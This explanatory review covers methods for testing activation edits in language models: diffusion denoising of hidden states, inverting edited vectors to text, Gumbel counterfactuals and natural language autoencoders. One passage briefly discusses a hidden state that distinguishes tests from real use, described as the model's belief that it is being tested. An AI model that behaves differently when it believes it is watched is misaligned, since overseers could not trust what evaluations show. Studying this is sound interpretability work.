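Luo and colleagues describe the states their diffusion model generates from pure noise as nearly indistinguishable from real ones. They compared the two using the Fréchet distance, where lower means more similar. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, states from the largest diffusion model scored 0.53, compared with 0.22 for two samples of real states and 1.99 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. By this measure, the generated states are quite realistic but not perfect. The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so it could miss the kind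 of difference that an affine edit fails to correct.

Larger diffusion models trained on more data did better. With $C$ for the amount of computation used in training, the training loss followed

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169},$$

so about 60 times as much computation halves the gap to the lowest achievable loss. Steering towards positive sentiment improved along with the loss.

Denoising also improved the trade-off between fluency and the strength of the intended concept for sentiment, 500 sparse autoencoder features, and three personas (evil, flattering and prone to making things up). In one comparison using the evil persona, answers steered at strength 2 without denoising and at strength 3 with it both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency, but the denoised answers were more clearly evil. Denoising helped most with strong edits, which are the most likely to produce unrealistic hidden states.

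### Can denoising undo the edit?

The diffusion model has no information about which part of an edited state was changed intentionally, so it may treat the new value of the target property as an error and restore the old one.

Suppose a property is either singular (−1) or plural (1), both equally common, and the hidden state holds one or more identical copies of it. After an edit towards plural, a perfect diffusion model adds and removes noise with $t = 0.5$. Because all copies have the same value in every real state, the model sets them all to whichever value is closer to the average of the noisy copies.

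| Copies in the state | Copies edited to plural | Chance that all end up singular |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 8% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 72% |

Edits that change every copy of a property in the hidden state usually survive denoising, especially if there are several copies. Denoising usually undoes an edit that misses most of the copies. This is a concern for probe-based edits because a probe may use only one copy. If the output stays the same after such an edit, denoising may have restored the property. Researchers should therefore apply a separately trained probe both before and after denoising.

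Denoising can also change a property that nobody edited. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, applied the method to ESM-2, which predicts missing amino acids in a protein much as BERT predicts missing words. They repeatedly hid 10% of a protein's positions, edited the hidden states there and sampled new amino acids, for 30 rounds. As a control, they ran the procedure without steering. The table shows how much the proteins' hydrophobicity, or tendency to repel water, changed.

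| Starting proteins | Without denoising | With denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Low hydrophobicity | +0.35 | +1.15 |
| High hydrophobicity | −0.28 | +0.54 |

Resampling alone moved both groups towards the middle, while denoising pushed both upwards. Any experiment that uses denoising needs this control, because such a drift could otherwise look like the effect of the edit.

Denoising strengthened the intended change when combined with steering. At a moderate steering strength, the difference in hydrophobicity between steering up and steering down was 0.11 without denoising and 0.97 with it. At the highest strength, the difference was 1.40 without denoising and 3.38 with it. Comparing the two directions removes the constant upward drift, so denoising didn't undo the edits here. Perhaps the later layers respond more predictably to realistic states, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

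Hinjos and Urcelay used the diffusion model's loss on a hidden state to measure how unusual the state was. Strong steering raised this loss from 0.87 to 1.74, and one round of denoising lowered it to 0.94. The same network repairs the state and scores the result, which is like judging an edit with the probe that guided it. When they ran ESM-2 on the finished proteins, the hidden states were no more typical with denoising than without it.

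### A natural state can be the wrong counterfactual

Suppose we edit the hidden state at the blank in "The boy with the key ___ the door" so that it encodes a plural subject. The right counterfactual is close to the state from "The boys with the key ___ the door". A state from an unrelated sentence about dogs would also be natural and encode a plural subject, but it would be the wrong counterfactual because nearly everything else it encodes would be different.

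A preference for likely states can make an edit change more than intended. Because subjects and nearby nouns usually agree in number, denoising might also change "key" to "keys" in the hidden state. The same correlation affects an affine edit if researchers calculate its averages from ordinary sentences, but they can avoid this by balancing the data.

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a similar model that also takes a text description, such as "Be helpful". The method moves a hidden state partway to noise under a description of its current behaviour, then regenerates it under a description of the desired behaviour. This makes the model less likely to restore the old value. But the model learns which states usually accompany a description, so it can also introduce other properties that tend to occur with the target property. Shi and colleagues tested the method on steering and classification,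 not on whether a language model uses a particular property.

The right counterfactual may also be a state that no real input produces. Li and colleagues successfully edited Othello-GPT's hidden states to represent boards that no game could reach. A diffusion model trained on real games would probably move such a state towards a reachable board, so the researchers would no longer be testing the board they intended.

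A realistic state at one token can also conflict with the states around it. Luo and colleagues model each token separately, so their method can't detect the conflict when the state at the blank encodes a plural subject but the states for the earlier words still encode "boy". Closeness to real states also doesn't prove that an edit works through the model's normal mechanism, as Liu and Chen showed with planted pathways.

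Fluent text doesn't prove that the hidden states were realistic. Jin and colleagues trained a network to move hidden states in several steps so that a language model would write suitable text about a described concept. The training did not reward staying close to real states. Yet on concepts absent from training, their method scored 1.02 and 1.11 out of 2 on the two Gemma-2 models, compared with 0.76 and 1.09 for prompting.

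Where researchers can write matched sentences, they can test for the right counterfactual directly. With $h$ for the state from "The boy with the key", $h^*$ for the state from "The boys with the key" and $h'$ for the edited state, they could calculate

$$\frac{\|h' - h^*\|}{\|h - h^*\|}.$$

A ratio below 1 means the edit brought the state closer to the real counterfactual. Even a good edit might not reach 0, since the states for "boy" and "boys" can differ in more than number. Comparing the ratio before and after denoising would show whether denoising helped.

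### Combining denoising with a probe's gradient

No published experiment seems to have combined a diffusion model of hidden states with a probe's gradient to test a mechanism. K-Steering follows a classifier's gradient but has no model of the natural distribution. Luo and colleagues used a diffusion model to repair edits, but made those edits with fixed vectors rather than a gradient. In November 2026, Hinjos and Urcelay still listed gradient-guided denoising as future work.

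Researchers already do this with images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes several methods that use a classifier's gradient to guide a diffusion model towards an image of a different class. Ordinary classifiers work badly on the noisy images in the middle of this process, so a method called DiME estimates the clean image at each step and applies the classifier to that. This takes about 1,800 steps per image. Another method, DVCE, adds a penalty for moving too far from the original image.

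The same approach could work for hidden states. If $\hat{u}$ is the diffusion model's prediction of $\epsilon - z_0$, the estimated clean state is

$$\hat{z}_0 = z_t - t\,\hat{u}.$$

Each step would remove a little noise and also follow the gradient of the probe's loss on $\hat{z}_0$. The gradient would push the state towards the new value while the diffusion model kept it realistic. This would be safer than denoising a finished edit, because the probe's gradient could counteract a return to the old value. This method could still produce a realistic state that differs from the original in other ways, so it would need a penalty like DVCE's.

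The arithmetic models would be a good place to test this, since ordinary gradient edits failed there. The model that computes $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers could calculate every real hidden state and compare the edited ones with them. For example, an edit that changes $a^2$ from 61 to 100 while keeping $b$ at 7 should end near the state for $a = 10$ or $a = 103$, which both square to 100 modulo 113, and the model should answer 51. An edit that ended near a real state with a different $b$ would produce a natural state but the wrong counterfactual, and the model's answer would usually be wrong too.

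## Turning edited hidden states back into text

Researchers can't see what else an edit has changed by inspecting the hidden state, and validation probes cover only the properties that researchers thought to label. If an edit towards "female" also turns a doctor into a nurse, a probe for verb tense won't detect the change, but someone reading a sentence decoded from the edited state would notice it at once.

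Researchers can turn an edited hidden state back into text by inverting it, or searching for a text that would produce that state. They can also generate text with the edited model while reusing the random draws that produced the original text.

### Inverting a representation

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, inverted edited representations of short biographies. Their encoder, GTR-base, averages its final-layer states over a whole text to give one vector. With $\mathrm{enc}$ for the encoder and $f$ for the edit, the counterfactual text is

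$$s' = \mathrm{enc}^{-1}\big(f(\mathrm{enc}(s))\big).$$

No formula gives $\mathrm{enc}^{-1}$, so they approximate it with two trained networks, following a method that Morris and colleagues published in 2023:

1. The first network guesses a text from the target vector.
2. The encoder turns this guess into a vector.
3. The second network receives the guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a better guess.
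4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the vectors are close enough or the computing budget runs out.

They tried the affine edit from Singh and colleagues, which matches a group's average and covariance, and a stronger version that pushes the vector further along the difference between the two averages. They also tried erasure with LEACE. The table shows three cases from a random sample they printed.

| Edit | Inverted without the edit | Inverted after the edit |
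|---|---|---|
| Stronger affine, to female | He has the credentials of an MD | She has the credentials of an RN (registered nurse) |
| Affine, to female | He holds a certificate from a board of pediatrics | She holds one from an academy of nurse practitioners |
| Affine, to male | Naomi, a nurse, has a master's degree in nursing | Naomi, still "she" and still a nurse, has one in cardiology |

The edits were supposed to change gender, but the first two also changed the person's occupation. The third kept the gender and changed the degree. The first text also has a new licence number, which is unrelated to gender and probably comes from the inversion.

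### What the gender edits changed

Native English speakers marked the person in each text as male, female or unclear. The table shows how often they chose the gender opposite to the biography's label, based on 100 judgments per cell.

| Edit | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Affine, female to male | 3% | 82% |
| Affine, male to female | 10% | 86% |
| Stronger affine, female to male | 12% | 84% |
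| Stronger affine, male to female | 9% | 88% |
| Erasure, originally female | 11% | 66% |
| Erasure, originally male | 5% | 32% |

The affine edits usually worked. Erasure is meant to make the original gender irrelevant, and afterwards it hardly mattered. Raters judged 66% of the originally female biographies and 64% of the originally male ones to be about men. Compared this way, the erasure results look better than "mixed", which is how Avitan and colleagues describe them. The inversion networks still had to write a pronoun, and they mostly wrote "he". Only 4 to 8% of the erased texts left the gender unclear, so anyone who read just one would wrongly conclude that the edit had given the person a gender.

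To find other changes, the researchers compared word frequencies in about 14,500 biographies. For each word $w$ they calculated

$$\log\frac{p(w \mid \text{edited, then inverted})}{p(w \mid \text{inverted without an edit})}.$$

Both sets of texts went through the inversion, so changes that it makes to every text largely cancel out. The affine edit towards female made "maternal", "newborn" and "domestic" more common, and "enterprise", "prof" and "hardware" less common. The edit towards male made "developer" and "managers" more common, and "caring" and "classrooms" less common. In doctors' biographies, "Ms" often replaced "Dr." The lists also contain "wallpapers" and several ten-digit numbers. The ranking included any word that occurred at least five times, so a single rare word in it is weak evidence.

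There are two possible explanations for the shift in occupations. The affine edit may have changed the occupation encoded in the vector, because occupation differs on average between men's and women's biographies. Or the vector may have kept the old occupation, and the inversion networks may have learned from real biographies to write "RN" more readily when a vector resembles those from women's biographies. A separately trained occupation probe, applied to the edited vector, could distinguish these explanations.

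Avitan and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict occupation from the texts. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy and the typical gap between men and women, in percentage points.

| Training texts | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.4% | 14.3 |
| Inverted without an edit | 81.5% | 13.7 |
| Originals without pronouns and other gender markers | 85.3% | 11.2 |
| Originals plus erased versions | 86.6% | 13.0 |
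| Originals plus affine counterfactuals | 86.1% | 12.1 |
| Originals plus stronger affine counterfactuals | 85.8% | 10.6 |

Adding counterfactuals narrowed the gap, although only the stronger edit did better than deleting the gender markers. The narrower gap doesn't show that the edit was selective. If the edit turned a doctor's biography into a nurse's, the biography would presumably keep the label "physician" in the training data, and that could narrow the gap too.

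### Errors from the inversion itself

Training on texts that were inverted without any edit lowered accuracy by almost five points. Inversion alone therefore degrades information about occupation, and some apparent side effects of an edit may come from the inversion instead. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two, since inversion also changes numbers and places and rewords sentences.

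Fluency is a poor indicator of these errors, because inversion made the biographies more predictable even as it got details wrong. Perplexity, measured with the language model Mistral 7B, was 22.6 for the original biographies, 18.2 after inversion without an edit, and between 18.3 and 19.1 after inversion with an edit.

The human ratings of quality also look worse than the paper's summary of them. For the affine edit from female to male, raters preferred the grammar of the original in 37 of 100 pairs and that of the edited text in 6, with 57 ties. The paper tested whether the original won more than half of all 100 pairs, which counted ties against the original, and found no significant preference (p = 1.00). Without the ties, the original won 37 of 43. The original also won more often than the edited text on grammar for all six edits. Raters didn't compare the edited texts with unedited inversions,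 so the inversion may account for much of the preference for the originals.

### Reusing the randomness behind a sentence

Inversion uses separate networks to turn the edited vector into text, while Gumbel counterfactuals, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2024, use the edited model itself. These counterfactuals show how an existing sentence would have read if the edit had been in place when the model generated it.

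Simply generating the sentence again doesn't answer this, because a language model picks each word at random according to its probabilities. Two texts from the same model will usually differ even with no edit at all. To take luck out of the comparison, researchers write the random choice as a score plus noise:

$$\text{next word} = \arg\max_w\,\big(\log p(w) + g_w\big).$$

If each $g_w$ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long right tail, this picks each word $w$ with probability exactly $p(w)$. All the randomness is now in the noise, so researchers can reuse the same noise when they change the model.

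Suppose a model has written "The nurse forgot the keys", and its options after "forgot" were "her" (probability 0.6), "his" (0.1) and "the" (0.3). An edit then swaps the probabilities of "her" and "his". The noise used to sample the original sentence wasn't recorded, but the model chose "the", so that word's total of log probability plus noise must have been the highest. Hindsight Gumbel sampling draws random noise consistent with that choice. It first draws the highest total, then draws the other totals from distributions cut off at that value, and subtracts the log probabilities to get the noise. The table shows one such draw.

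| Word | $\log p$ before | Inferred noise | Total before | $\log p$ after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | −0.51 | 0.61 | 0.10 | −2.30 | −1.69 |
| his | −2.30 | 0.80 | −1.50 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| the | −1.20 | 2.00 | **0.80** | −1.20 | **0.80** |

With this noise, the edited model still outputs "the". Other draws of the noise give other results, and the next table shows the probabilities over all draws.

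| Word in the original sentence | Edited model writes "her" | "his" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| her | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| his | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| the | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Generated again with new noise | 10% | 60% | 30% |

If the original word was "the", reusing the noise keeps it after the edit 67% of the time, compared with 30% if the edited model generates a word afresh. Reusing the noise also reproduces the original sentence exactly if the edit changes nothing, whereas inversion changes the text even without an edit.

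To generate a whole sentence, researchers repeat this at every word. Once one word changes, it becomes part of the model's input and changes the probabilities of later words, so a different pronoun early on can change the rest of a paragraph. The edit causes those later differences too, but they may result only from the changed word and not from anything else the edit did to the hidden state.

Using this method, Ravfogel and colleagues found that commonly used interventions have considerable undesired side effects. Chance differences between two samples can't explain that result. But a set of sentences can still miss side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which measures how steering one behaviour affects others in a list of 67, points out that a side effect shows up only when the affected behaviour has an opportunity to occur. For example, an edit that turns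 doctors into nurses would seem selective if it were tested only on sentences about the weather.

The counterfactuals also depend on the choice of noise, because the model's probabilities alone don't determine what it "would have" written. Another way to pick a word is to lay the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and draw a random point. In the order "her", "his", "the", the word "the" covers 0.7 to 1 both before and after the edit, so it always stays. In the order "her", "the", "his", it covers 0.6 to 0.9 before the edit, and "his" covers all of that afterwards, so "the" always becomes "his". This scheme and the Gumbel scheme both give every word the right probability, but the Gumbel scheme is a sensible choice because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary order and never switches to a word that has become less likely relative to the original one.

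Other researchers keep the model fixed and change the text. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, ask how a story about Captain Lyra would have unfolded if the model had named the captain Maeve. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers noise from students' writing and uses it to control how closely a new version resembles the original. Because students wrote the originals, the recovered noise is only what a language model would have needed to produce them.

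### Describing a hidden state in words

Avitan and colleagues' vectors summarise a whole text, but a gradient edit usually changes the hidden states of single tokens in a model's middle layers. Natural language autoencoders can describe such states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a hidden state and another to rebuild it from the description alone. Researchers could describe a state before and after a gradient edit and compare the descriptions.

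These descriptions can contain information that nobody asked about. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B had to identify hidden attributes of a document, such as the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model did better with descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states than with the document itself.

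They also work to some extent on states constructed by researchers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) made states by adding and subtracting others, as in the analogy "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. But *VERS* (2026), which edits such descriptions to obtain steering directions, found that its system reconstructed states taken from written reasoning much less accurately than those taken from web pages and chats. Gradient edits may produce even less familiar states.

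A description can also track a state while misidentifying it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a state that differs between tests and real use, which the description presents as the model's belief that someone is testing it. The same experiments would give the same results if the state encoded only how artificial the prompt looks. Training rewards the whole description for how well the state can be rebuilt from it, so one wrong claim among several right ones may reduce the reward only slightly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately.

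### From a readable sentence to the model's behaviour

An inversion network outputs text for any vector, even one that no sentence produces. Researchers can check for this by encoding the new text $s'$ and measuring its distance from the edited vector $h'$, $\|\mathrm{enc}(s') - h'\|$. If this distance is within 0.1 for unedited vectors but only within 0.5 for edited ones, the text generated from an edited vector is at best the closest match the networks could produce.

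Even an exact match would not show how a model uses the state. In their experiment, Avitan and colleagues edited the state after the encoder's last layer, so there were no later layers to use the new gender.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model writes text under steering and later makes a choice with the steering switched off. The model then processes exactly the same words without any steering and makes the choice again. If the probabilities of its choices differ between the two runs, the hidden states kept from the steered run carried an influence that the words did not.

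The same comparison would work for an edited state and the sentence recovered from it by inversion. If the edit makes the model write "lock" and the recovered sentence reads "The boys with the keys" up to the verb, researchers can give the unedited model those words and compare the probability of "lock" with its probability after the edit. If the two are very different, the sentence is missing something that the later layers use.
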